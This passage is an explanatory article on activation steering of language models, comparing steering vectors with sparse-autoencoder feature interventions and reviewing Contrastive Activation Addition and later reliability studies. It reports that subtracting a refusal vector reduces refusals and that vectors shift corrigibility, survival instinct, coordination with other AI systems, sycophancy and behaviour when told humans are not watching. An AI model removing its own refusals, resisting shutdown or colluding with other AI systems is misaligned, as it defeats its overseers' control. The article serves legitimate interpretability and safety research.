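# Single-layer activation steering and how it compares with feature-level interventions

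## How a steering vector and a feature intervention change a model's activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. In the simplest version, a researcher picks one layer, prepares a list of numbers that represents a behaviour or topic, such as flattery or weddings, and adds it to the activations at that layer for token after token. The list is called a *steering vector*, and adding it at only one layer is called *single-layer steering*. This method needs few examples and little computing, so it is the usual baseline for more elaborate methods.

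Many of those methods act on *features*. A feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions that a second, much smaller network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), extracts from the model's activations. People can often name what a feature represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. A feature intervention increases a feature's value, holds it at a fixed level, or removes the feature. Researchers disagree about whether this controls a model better than a single steering vector does. Mathematically, the two methods are much more similar than their names suggest.

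### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in a text a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and turns the last token's final list into a probability for every possible next token. The model then adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats the process. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and one can picture it as a point or an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

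Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting list of numbers plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever is added to the stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove what earlier layers added. Steering at a single layer therefore also affects later layers. For example, a vector added at layer 15 of 30 is part of the input to all fifteen layers above.

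Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, can also carry the addition from one token to later tokens, but not to earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model computes the same activation at the word "bar" in both, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later.

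### Concepts as directions

Adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations makes sense as a way to change the topic if topics correspond to directions in the space of activations. The idea that they do is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. An early sign of this came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language models assigned to single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. This pattern is famous, but it was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

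The strong form of the hypothesis is that models represent all features as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some features this way. In this debate, "feature" means any concept or relation in the input, whether or not an autoencoder is used. The strong form looks false, because in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the representations of the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. The weak form is hard to disprove, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it was never meant to cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that such claims have a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

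A small model of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Probes for black against white stones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" stones against "yours" reached 99%, because the model encoded the stones relative to the player whose turn it was.

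The survey gives two further cautions about steering. First, a probe can detect a concept in an activation even if the rest of the model never uses it, so being able to read a concept does not guarantee that steering with it will change behaviour. Second, the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the model computes its probabilities, but experimenters mostly find steering strongest in the middle layers. In one study of six traits, including refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Nobody has explained this mismatch, so the case for steering at a middle layer is based on experiments.

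The companion to this hypothesis is *superposition*, the idea that a model can hold more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear readout must recover each of them. But because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, steering strongly towards one concept also steers weakly towards many others. For example, if two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.1, adding ten units of one raises the reading along the other by one unit.

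### Adding one vector at one layer

Write h for the activation of a token at the chosen layer. Single-layer steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the *steering strength*. The layers above then run on h′ instead of h.

The commonest recipe for v is *difference in means*, or DiffMean. It starts from *contrast data*, examples that show a behaviour and examples that lack it; these may be ordinary replies, or multiple-choice questions with the answer filled in both ways. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, define the vector as

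v = (average activation on the positive examples) − (average activation on the negative examples)

One can also train v by gradient descent, but difference in means needs no training at all, only two averages and a subtraction.

Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. Two positive examples give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two negative ones give (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 2). The positives average (3, 1, 1) and the negatives average (1, 0, 1), so subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 1, 0).

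The third entry varies between 0 and 2 equally in both groups, perhaps because it follows the subject of the text, so it cancels when the group averages are subtracted. The second entry equals 1 in three of the four examples, and v has a 1 there only because a single negative example has −1. That difference may reflect the behaviour, or it may be an accident of the sample. Averaging over a few hundred examples would remove an accidental difference, but not a consistent one that is unrelated to the behaviour. If the positive texts were all longer than the negative ones, for example, v would also reflect length.

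The vector has length √5, about 2.24. Dividing by that gives a vector of length one, (0.89, 0.45, 0), after which α alone sets the size of the push. Wu and colleagues normalise most of their vectors this way and then express α as a multiple of the largest activation they observe for the concept. Now take a new token with h = (1, 0, 2):

- at α = 2, h′ = (2.79, 0.89, 2);
- at α = 10, h′ = (9.94, 4.47, 2).

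The original h also has length 2.24. At strength 2, the added vector is slightly shorter than h. At strength 10, it is more than four times as long as h, so the layers above receive mostly v. Some experimenters shrink h′ back to the length of h so that later layers receive activations of a familiar size. Here, that turns the strength-10 result into (2.01, 0.90, 0.40). The third entry, which v does not touch, has dropped from 2 to 0.40, so most of whatever it meant to the model is lost.

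Too large a dose, or too long a one, shows up in the text. In Xie (2025), *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, a constant push during mathematical reasoning could end in a single word over and over ("Since Since Since"). Xie's remedy is a strength that fades as the text grows:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where t counts the generated tokens from zero, and ω and k set how fast the strength falls. With ω = 1 and k = 3, the first token receives the full dose, the second an eighth of it and the third a twenty-seventh. The schedule depends on how far the model has got, and takes no account of what the text is about.

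### The sparse autoencoder

To compute a difference in means, researchers must first name a behaviour and collect examples of it. They can train an SAE without doing either, using a model's activations on ordinary text, and then investigate what its features might mean.

It has two halves. The *encoder* turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature and nearly all entries zero. The *decoder* tries to rebuild x from that list:

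z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_F d_F + b_dec

W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are learned parameters, and F is the number of features. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive values as well. The entry z_f is the activation value of feature f, and d_f is its *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation when active. The *reconstruction error*, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the rebuilt activation misses.

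Training pulls in two directions, towards a small error and towards few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1‖d_1‖ + z_2‖d_2‖ + … + z_F‖d_F‖)

where λ sets the price of activity. The lengths ‖d_i‖ in the penalty close a loophole. Without them the network could make every z_i tiny and every d_i long, rebuild x exactly as before, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. Other designs count the active features instead of adding up their sizes. The autoencoders of Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models which Jørgensen and Hansen use, belong to that group.

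Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the activations reconstructed from those features explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

A feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and steering uses only the decoder vector. The encoder vector is used to detect the feature, and to do this well it has to discount whatever tends to occur alongside the feature, so it need not resemble the feature itself. The decoder vector is the direction the feature adds to the activation, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen use it to represent the feature.

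### Adding, clamping and setting to zero

The plainest feature intervention adds the decoder direction at a fixed strength:

x′ = x + αd_f

This is single-layer steering with v = d_f. Xie writes a single formula for both methods and lets v be either a mean difference or a decoder direction. The "SAE" steering in Wu and colleagues' main results is the same operation. The methods differ here only in where the direction comes from.

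*Clamping* looks more different. It sets the feature's activation to a chosen value α whatever the input. In the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, one runs the encoder on x, decodes to get x̂, and keeps the error e = x − x̂. One then replaces z_f with α, leaves every other entry of z alone, and decodes again. Only one term of the sum has changed, from z_f d_f to αd_f, so the new output is

x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f

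The last step adds e back. Since x̂ + e = x, the result is

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

The millions of other features cancel, along with the biases and the error, so the only parts of the autoencoder left are the feature's direction, d_f, and its activation, z_f. Like steering, clamping therefore adds a single vector at a single layer, with a strength that depends on the input.

If α = 4, clamping adds 3.5 times the decoder direction on a token where z_f = 0.5, adds it once where z_f = 3, and subtracts it once where z_f = 5. *Setting a feature to zero* is clamping with α = 0. It gives x − z_f d_f, which leaves the activation unchanged on tokens where the feature was inactive. The following example compares the operations on two made-up activations, with d_f = (1, 0, 0).

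| Operation | New activation | x = (1, 0, 2), z_f = 0.5 | x = (3.5, 1, 1), z_f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction at strength 4 | x + 4d_f | (5, 0, 2) | (7.5, 1, 1) |
| Clamp the feature to 4 | x + (4 − z_f)d_f | (4.5, 0, 2) | (4.5, 1, 1) |
| Set the feature to zero | x − z_f d_f | (0.5, 0, 2) | (0.5, 1, 1) |

Addition keeps the gap of 2.5 between the tokens in the first entry. Clamping closes it, because it brings the feature's contribution to the same level everywhere. (The level is nominal. Run the encoder again on the clamped activation and it will not in general return 4, since its weights and the decoder direction are different vectors.)

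When the aim is to strengthen a feature, the dependence on the input matters little in practice. On average, fewer than 300 of the 34 million features are active on a token, so the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Wherever z_f = 0, clamping to α is the same as adding αd_f. Even where the feature is active, the difference is small at the usual strengths. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results, in one case to ten times its maximum. Since z_f lies between zero and the maximum, clamping at that setting adds between nine and ten times the maximum, which is within ten per cent of a constant steering vector.

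The two methods differ when used to remove a concept. Setting a feature to zero subtracts only what the encoder detected on each token, so tokens where the feature was inactive don't change. Steering with a fixed vector at negative strength subtracts the same amount from every token, including the great majority where the concept was absent.

### If the reconstruction error stays out

The derivation depends on its last step. Without it the layers above receive

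x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f = x − e + (α − z_f)d_f

and the extra −e applies to every token, whether or not the feature has anything to do with it. Even if α happened to equal z_f everywhere, so that the intervention changed no feature at all, the model would run on x̂ in place of x. For the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries that could mean losing up to 35% of the variance in the activations. A larger dictionary helps only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from the finding that the error falls towards a constant as dictionaries grow, and the constant is above zero. An experiment that omits e and then reports damaged text has measured the autoencoder's faults together with the effect of the feature. Decoding without changing any feature would separate the two.

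Restoring e also puts back any part of a concept that the dictionary did not capture, so setting a feature to zero may leave some of the concept in the model's activations.

### What "more targeted" could mean

People who prefer feature interventions often call them more targeted, and the formulas allow at least three readings of that.

A feature's decoder direction could be cleaner than a steering vector because it isn't computed from a set of contrasting examples. Real examples can differ in length, tone or subject as well as in the behaviour, and the toy vector (2, 1, 0) may have picked up its second entry by chance. But to use a decoder direction, someone has to find the right feature among millions, its label may be wrong, and the dictionary may have no entry for the behaviour at all. Experiments have to determine which direction is cleaner for each concept.

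Clamping a feature makes the size of the change depend on the input, though at high strengths the size hardly varies. A steering vector can also do this, without an autoencoder. For a steering vector v of length one, the dot product h·v measures how far the activation h already points along v, and replacing h with h + (α − h·v)v sets that dot product to α. With the toy vector and α = 4, this adds 3.11 units along v to the activation (1, 0, 2) but only 0.87 to (3, 1, 1), whose dot product with v was already 3.13. The SAE's advantage here is that an encoder that works well outputs exactly zero for the feature on unrelated text, whereas a dot product is almost never exactly zero because every direction that overlaps with v contributes to it.

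Or it could mean fewer *side effects*, which are unintended changes such as lost fluency or ability. Users would care about this most, and no formula can determine it. Side effects also depend heavily on the strength of the intervention. When Wu and colleagues raised the strength, the model's replies followed the instruction less well under every steering method they tried. A method can therefore seem to have few side effects because it was applied too weakly to change much, so comparing side effects is of little use unless both methods produce the same amount of the intended change.

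## Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2

Researchers often use *Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA) to build a baseline steering vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; often cited as "Rimsky et al.") tested the method on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open models of that year. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so its scores are of historical interest. Researchers still use CAA, though in variants that people tend to call by the same name.

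### Activation addition from one pair of prompts

CAA grew out of activation addition, a simpler method that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. A researcher writes two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. The researcher then runs the model on each prompt and, at one layer, subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, position by position. This gives a sequence of difference vectors, which the researcher multiplies by a steering strength and adds to the activations of a new prompt, starting from its first token.

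Most of the early tests used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt at the sixth layer, which worked best, raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The wedding vector cut perplexity by 12.5% on sentences from wedding-related documents and left it almost unchanged on others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence helped nearly as much on the related sentences but raised perplexity by 13% on the rest, so adding the vector did not have the same effect as inserting the word.

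Vectors made from a single pair are unreliable, however. On GPT-2 XL, "Love" minus "Hate" worked, but "Love" minus a blank did not. A vector made from "Anger" and "Calm" worked on GPT-2 XL but failed on the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. With the love vector, OPT, another model from Meta, continued 56.4% of negative film reviews in a positive tone, up from 44.5%, but its disfluency score more than doubled, from 9.4 to 21.0. These interventions were large; at its working strength of 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to.

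### The recipe

Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds of pairs, all in one strict format. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Take a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, of which one shows the behaviour. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
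2. Make two copies of the question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the opposite letter.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at the position of the letter.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average these differences over all pairs.
5. Rescale the vectors so that, within a layer, the vectors for all behaviours have the same length.
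6. Add the vector at each layer in turn, with strengths 1 and −1, and choose the layer where it changes the answers to held-out questions most.
7. To steer a reply, add the vector at that layer to every token position after the user's prompt.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a difference in means over matched pairs.

Reading the activation at a single letter makes sense because the letter commits the model to an answer, even though "A" on its own has nothing to do with corrigibility. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after a sycophantic choice (one that tells users what they want to hear), it gave reasons for agreeing, even where it would normally have disagreed. Because the two copies are identical up to the last letter, the format also removes many of the accidental differences that *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns about, such as length, syntax and answer format.

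The letter itself remains as a possible contaminant. Suppose the behaviour contributes b to each difference, and having A in place of B contributes u. If A is the behaviour's letter in a share p of the questions, the average comes to

b + (2p − 1)u

With p = 0.5 the letter cancels, but with p = 0.6 a fifth of u stays in the vector. Two later papers therefore assign the letters at random: Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

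The number of pairs ran from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues measured most effects at strengths of 1 and −1 and produced their sample replies at 2 and −2. They restricted the range because larger values visibly damaged the text.

### What the vectors did to seven behaviours

The tests covered seven behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination, sycophancy, coordination with other AI systems, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct and refusal. Each behaviour had 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, scored by the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the scores at strengths −1, 0 and +1, with the vector added at layer 13.

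| Behaviour | 7B, multiple choice | 13B, multiple choice | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
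| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Many of these shifts are large. Corrigibility in the smaller model goes from 0.20 to 0.91 between the two strengths. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the method steers all seven behaviours consistently, but their scores here are less consistent than that. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy on multiple-choice questions in both models. In open-ended replies, the refusal vector had no effect at these strengths, and subtracting the AI coordination vector raised the score instead of lowering it. With 50 questions per behaviour and no error bars in the tables, the small differences may be noise.

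The survival instinct row measures the opposite of what its label suggests. The instructions to GPT-4 gave the highest score for being comfortable with shutdown, and in the sample reply with the vector added, the model invites the user to unplug it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same seven behaviours but counted the wish to keep running as the positive direction. Comparing the two sets of results for this behaviour therefore requires flipping the sign of one.

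Raj tested Llama 2 7B and three later models of about the same size, and found that control over free text was less consistent than control over multiple-choice answers. An AI judge rated replies from 0 to 4. Across the four models, average sycophancy rose from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector.

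On Llama 2 as well, subtracting the refusal vector has a larger effect than adding it. In the 7B model, subtracting the vector changed the multiple-choice score by 0.32, while adding it changed the score by 0.15. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the same asymmetry at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They suggest that safety training had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, which leaves more room to decrease refusal than to increase it.

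They also report that steering weakens as models grow, with the peak effect falling from about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. They fitted an exponential curve to this decline, but the curve has three free parameters and they had only three models, so its good fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. The results cover one behaviour in one model family, which is not enough to show whether larger models are generally harder to steer.

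### Against system prompts and fine-tuning

A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, is the obvious easy alternative to a steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of seven behaviours, one encouraging it and one discouraging it, and tested them on the 13B model. The vector alone scored higher than the encouraging prompt alone for four behaviours, and the prompt scored higher for myopic reward, sycophancy and refusal. Using both scored higher than the prompt alone for five of the seven. For hallucination, adding the vector to the prompt raised the score from 0.52 to 0.87.

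That prompt told the model that it hallucinates a lot, and it left the score slightly below the unprompted 0.54, so it was a weak baseline. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might exist, but consider it an advantage of CAA that nobody has to search for them. However, CAA still required a search over every layer and a range of vector strengths.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" also fine-tuned the 7B model, training its weights further on the same questions. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while making a vector took about five minutes on one. In open-ended replies, fine-tuning towards a behaviour produced more of it than adding the vector at strength 1 for five of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, fine-tuning scored 6.49 and the vector 4.70. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised corrigibility to 7.28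 but lowered refusal from 5.34 to 4.42.

The steering vector outperformed fine-tuning on myopic reward and sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result to fine-tuning on multiple choice failing to carry over to free text. Their accuracy figures point to a simpler explanation, that the model had learned little sycophancy to carry over. After training towards sycophancy, it picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tuned the learning rate or the length of training.

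The comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning did not hold side effects equal. The published general-knowledge scores cover only the steering vectors, so we cannot tell whether prompting or fine-tuning would have done less damage for the same effect on behaviour.

### The cost in general ability

To test whether steering harmed the model's general performance, Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each question to two options, and measured the average probability the 13B model assigned to the correct answer. This average was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with vectors at strengths 1 and −1, which they describe as no significant effect.

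This reading is generous, because random guessing between two options scores 0.5 on average and the unsteered model was only 0.13 above that. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which one might do to make a model more accurate, removed 0.06 of that margin, nearly half. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's average slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the average to 0.57.

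Raj asked how much steering a fixed loss of ability allows. For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj considered only strengths whose estimated loss on MMLU and two other tests stayed within a limit, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, and chose the one with the largest effect. Raj then checked both the effect and the loss on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed the check. A limit of three points gave 55 settings, of which 40 passed. The results for the one-point limit may look worse than they should, because wide confidence intervals alone can make a setting fail.

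Staying within the limit on those tests did not protect other abilities. At the three-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Still, the average drop suggests that a knowledge quiz is a poor way to measure the harm from steering, since it requires no chain of reasoning that constant steering could disrupt.

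### Why the middle layers

In the 7B model, which has 32 layers, the vectors worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours. In the 13B model the best layer was usually 14 or 15. Two observations by Panickssery and colleagues suggest why these layers work best. When they plotted the activations at the answer letter, examples that showed a behaviour separated from those that lacked it only about a third of the way through the model, and for refusal the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. A vector taken from an earlier layer therefore captures little of the behaviour. When they added the layer 13 vectors at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model has already used the information by then.

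So a useful layer needs enough processing below it to form the concept and enough above it to act on the concept. Tan and colleagues describe the best layer as the one whose level of abstraction matches the concept. Turner and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL, where the love vector worked best at layer 6 and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. This explanation is plausible and fits the sweeps, but nobody has used it to predict the best layer in advance. The search has to be repeated for each model, since the best layers were 35% to 52% of the way up in Raj's three 32-layer models but 63% to 70% of the way up in Qwen2.5 7B.

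The layer-13 vectors had a larger effect when added at some earlier layers than at layer 13 itself. The best layer for extracting a direction can therefore differ from the best layer for adding it, but CAA uses the same layer for both. CAA also leaves open whether smaller additions at several layers would have the same effect with less damage.

The layer sweep has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the steering strength. Activation norms grow from layer to layer, but Panickssery and colleagues used the same strength at every layer, so a layer may have looked poor because the steering vector was too small or too large relative to its activations. They acknowledge this limitation. Second, they chose the layer by its effect on the held-out test questions, which tends to overstate the effect. This probably matters less than the first weakness,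 because when Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and measured the effect on another, the average gain barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124.

### What later users kept and changed

Later papers still use the core of the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds its vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that end in opposite answers, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the same difference of means. Mayne and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where layer 14 worked best.

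There is much less agreement on where and how strongly to add the vector. Tan and colleagues say they follow CAA, but they add the vector only at the last token position. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) changes where the vector is extracted as well as where it is added, doing both just before the answer.

| Work | Positions that receive the vector | What the strength multiplies |
|---|---|---|
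| Turner and colleagues | The first tokens of the prompt | The raw difference from one pair |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Every position after the prompt | The average, rescaled to a common length across behaviours |
| Ali and colleagues | Every position | The average, rescaled to the typical length of a single pair's difference |
| Tan and colleagues | The last position only | The raw average |
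| *What Does Activation Steering Control?* | The position before the answer | The raw average |
| Raj | Every position from the start of the answer | The average, rescaled to a common length across behaviours |

On a multiple-choice question, only a few tokens separate the end of the prompt from the answer letter, so the choice between steering all of them and steering just the last should make only a modest difference. Steering every position makes a larger difference because the vector then also changes how the model processes the question. The difference grows in a long reply, where adding the vector at each of 300 tokens gives it far more opportunities to derail the text than adding it once. Turner and colleagues found that changing the very last position reliably broke GPT-2 XL's syntax, a problem that a test recording only the probabilities of A and B would not detect.

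Nor do equal strengths mean equal pushes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by measuring strength against the activation itself:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one. At α = 0.2 the addition is a fifth as long as the activation it changes, at any layer of any model. Raj reports a similar ratio, using the average activation length at the layer. Of all the later changes this is the most useful for comparisons, because without such a ratio a strength of 1 in one paper and a strength of 1 in another have nothing in common but the numeral.

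Raj added a better control by comparing each vector with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors moved the behaviour by 0.001 on average, against 0.124 for CAA, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and cannot come from disturbance alone. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises CAA for adding the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can leave two prompts at quite different levels of it. Averages over 50 questions hide this variation, including inputs on which the vector moves the model in the wrong direction.

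## A test of steering vectors on forty behaviours

Tan and colleagues set out to learn whether steering raises an average score by moving every answer a little, or by moving most answers a lot and some in the wrong direction. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to build vectors for 40 datasets. Most came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of test questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 behaviours. The selected datasets cover political and religious views, personality traits and an AI's attitude to being shut down. The researchers used 40% of the questions in each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

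The researchers steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's larger Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, the layers that worked best for most datasets in a sweep. When they repeated the sweep on the datasets that had responded worst, the best layer was nearly always the same, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the failures below.

### Steerability as a slope

A language model gives every possible next token a score, its *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities. For a question with two answers, Tan and colleagues measure the model's preference as

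m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

This difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At m = 0 the answers are equally likely, and at m = 1 the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. The researchers compute m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results by least squares. The slope is the *steerability*. Since the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is the sum of each strength times its m, divided by 7.

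The values in this table are invented.

| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Input B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

For input A, pairing the opposite strengths gives a slope of (1.5 × 4.6 + 1 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 1.6) / 7 = 1.5. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the intended answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Input B has a negative slope, which makes it an *anti-steerable input*, meaning that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. The average in the bottom row still rises smoothly from left to right, which hides input B's negative slope. The slope of the average always equals the mean of the individual slopes, so a dataset's steerability doesn't show how widely the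 individual inputs vary around it.

### Inputs that moved the wrong way

In the real data, steerability varied widely between inputs. Every dataset contained inputs with negative steerability, called anti-steerable inputs, and in several datasets these made up almost half the total. The datasets that responded best, such as one on accepting a harmless change of goals, had a single broad cluster of inputs around a high value. Datasets that responded badly more often had two separate clusters, as the questions on myopic reward did.

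Part of the split comes from how the answers are laid out. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B to the answers, as well as the words "Yes" and "No" in datasets that used them. Steering still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter or word. In many datasets, it worked better towards "Yes". The favoured letter varied by dataset. Steering worked better towards B in the goal-change dataset and towards A in one about the model identifying itself as a language model.

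The researchers call this *steerability bias*. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for one option, such as B, which adds a constant to m and so shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Steerability bias changes the slope. Suppose the slope is 2 when the intended answer is B and 0 when it is A. Balanced data give an average slope of 1, and correcting the model's preference for B changes neither slope. Randomising the letters keeps them out of the vector, but every question the vector is applied to still has lettered answers.

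These two biases explain much of the variation between inputs for some datasets but leave most of it unexplained for others. Other biases of the same kind may account for some of the rest, but they would be harder to find because researchers only label test questions for properties they have thought of.

### The same datasets failed in both models

The two models differ in size, design and training data, but datasets that were easy to steer in one tended to be easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between their steerabilities was 0.77, where 1 would mean the datasets fell in the same order for both models. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues add Gemma 2 2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama (called Llama 2 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another) and report high correlations between every pair of models. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

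That conclusion leaves two possibilities open. Different models might all represent some behaviours in a way that a single vector cannot capture, or the questions for those behaviours, which are the same for every model, might be bad. Models agreed less on how much the inputs within a dataset varied, at 0.47, so that variation depends partly on the model.

Other methods may depend more on the model than Contrastive Activation Addition does. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. The methods did not help many of the models and made some worse.

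### Changing the prompt

In practice, people apply steering vectors to prompts that differ from the ones the vectors came from. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues added a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either at the start of the user's message or in place of the standard system prompt. For example, to encourage the belief that nobody is watching, they told the model that it believes humans are not watching it, and to discourage the belief, they told it the opposite. They then took vectors from one kind of prompt and applied them to another, in four combinations.

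| Prompt the vector came from | Prompt it was applied to |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Standard prompt | User message discourages the behaviour |
| System prompt encourages the behaviour | User message discourages it |
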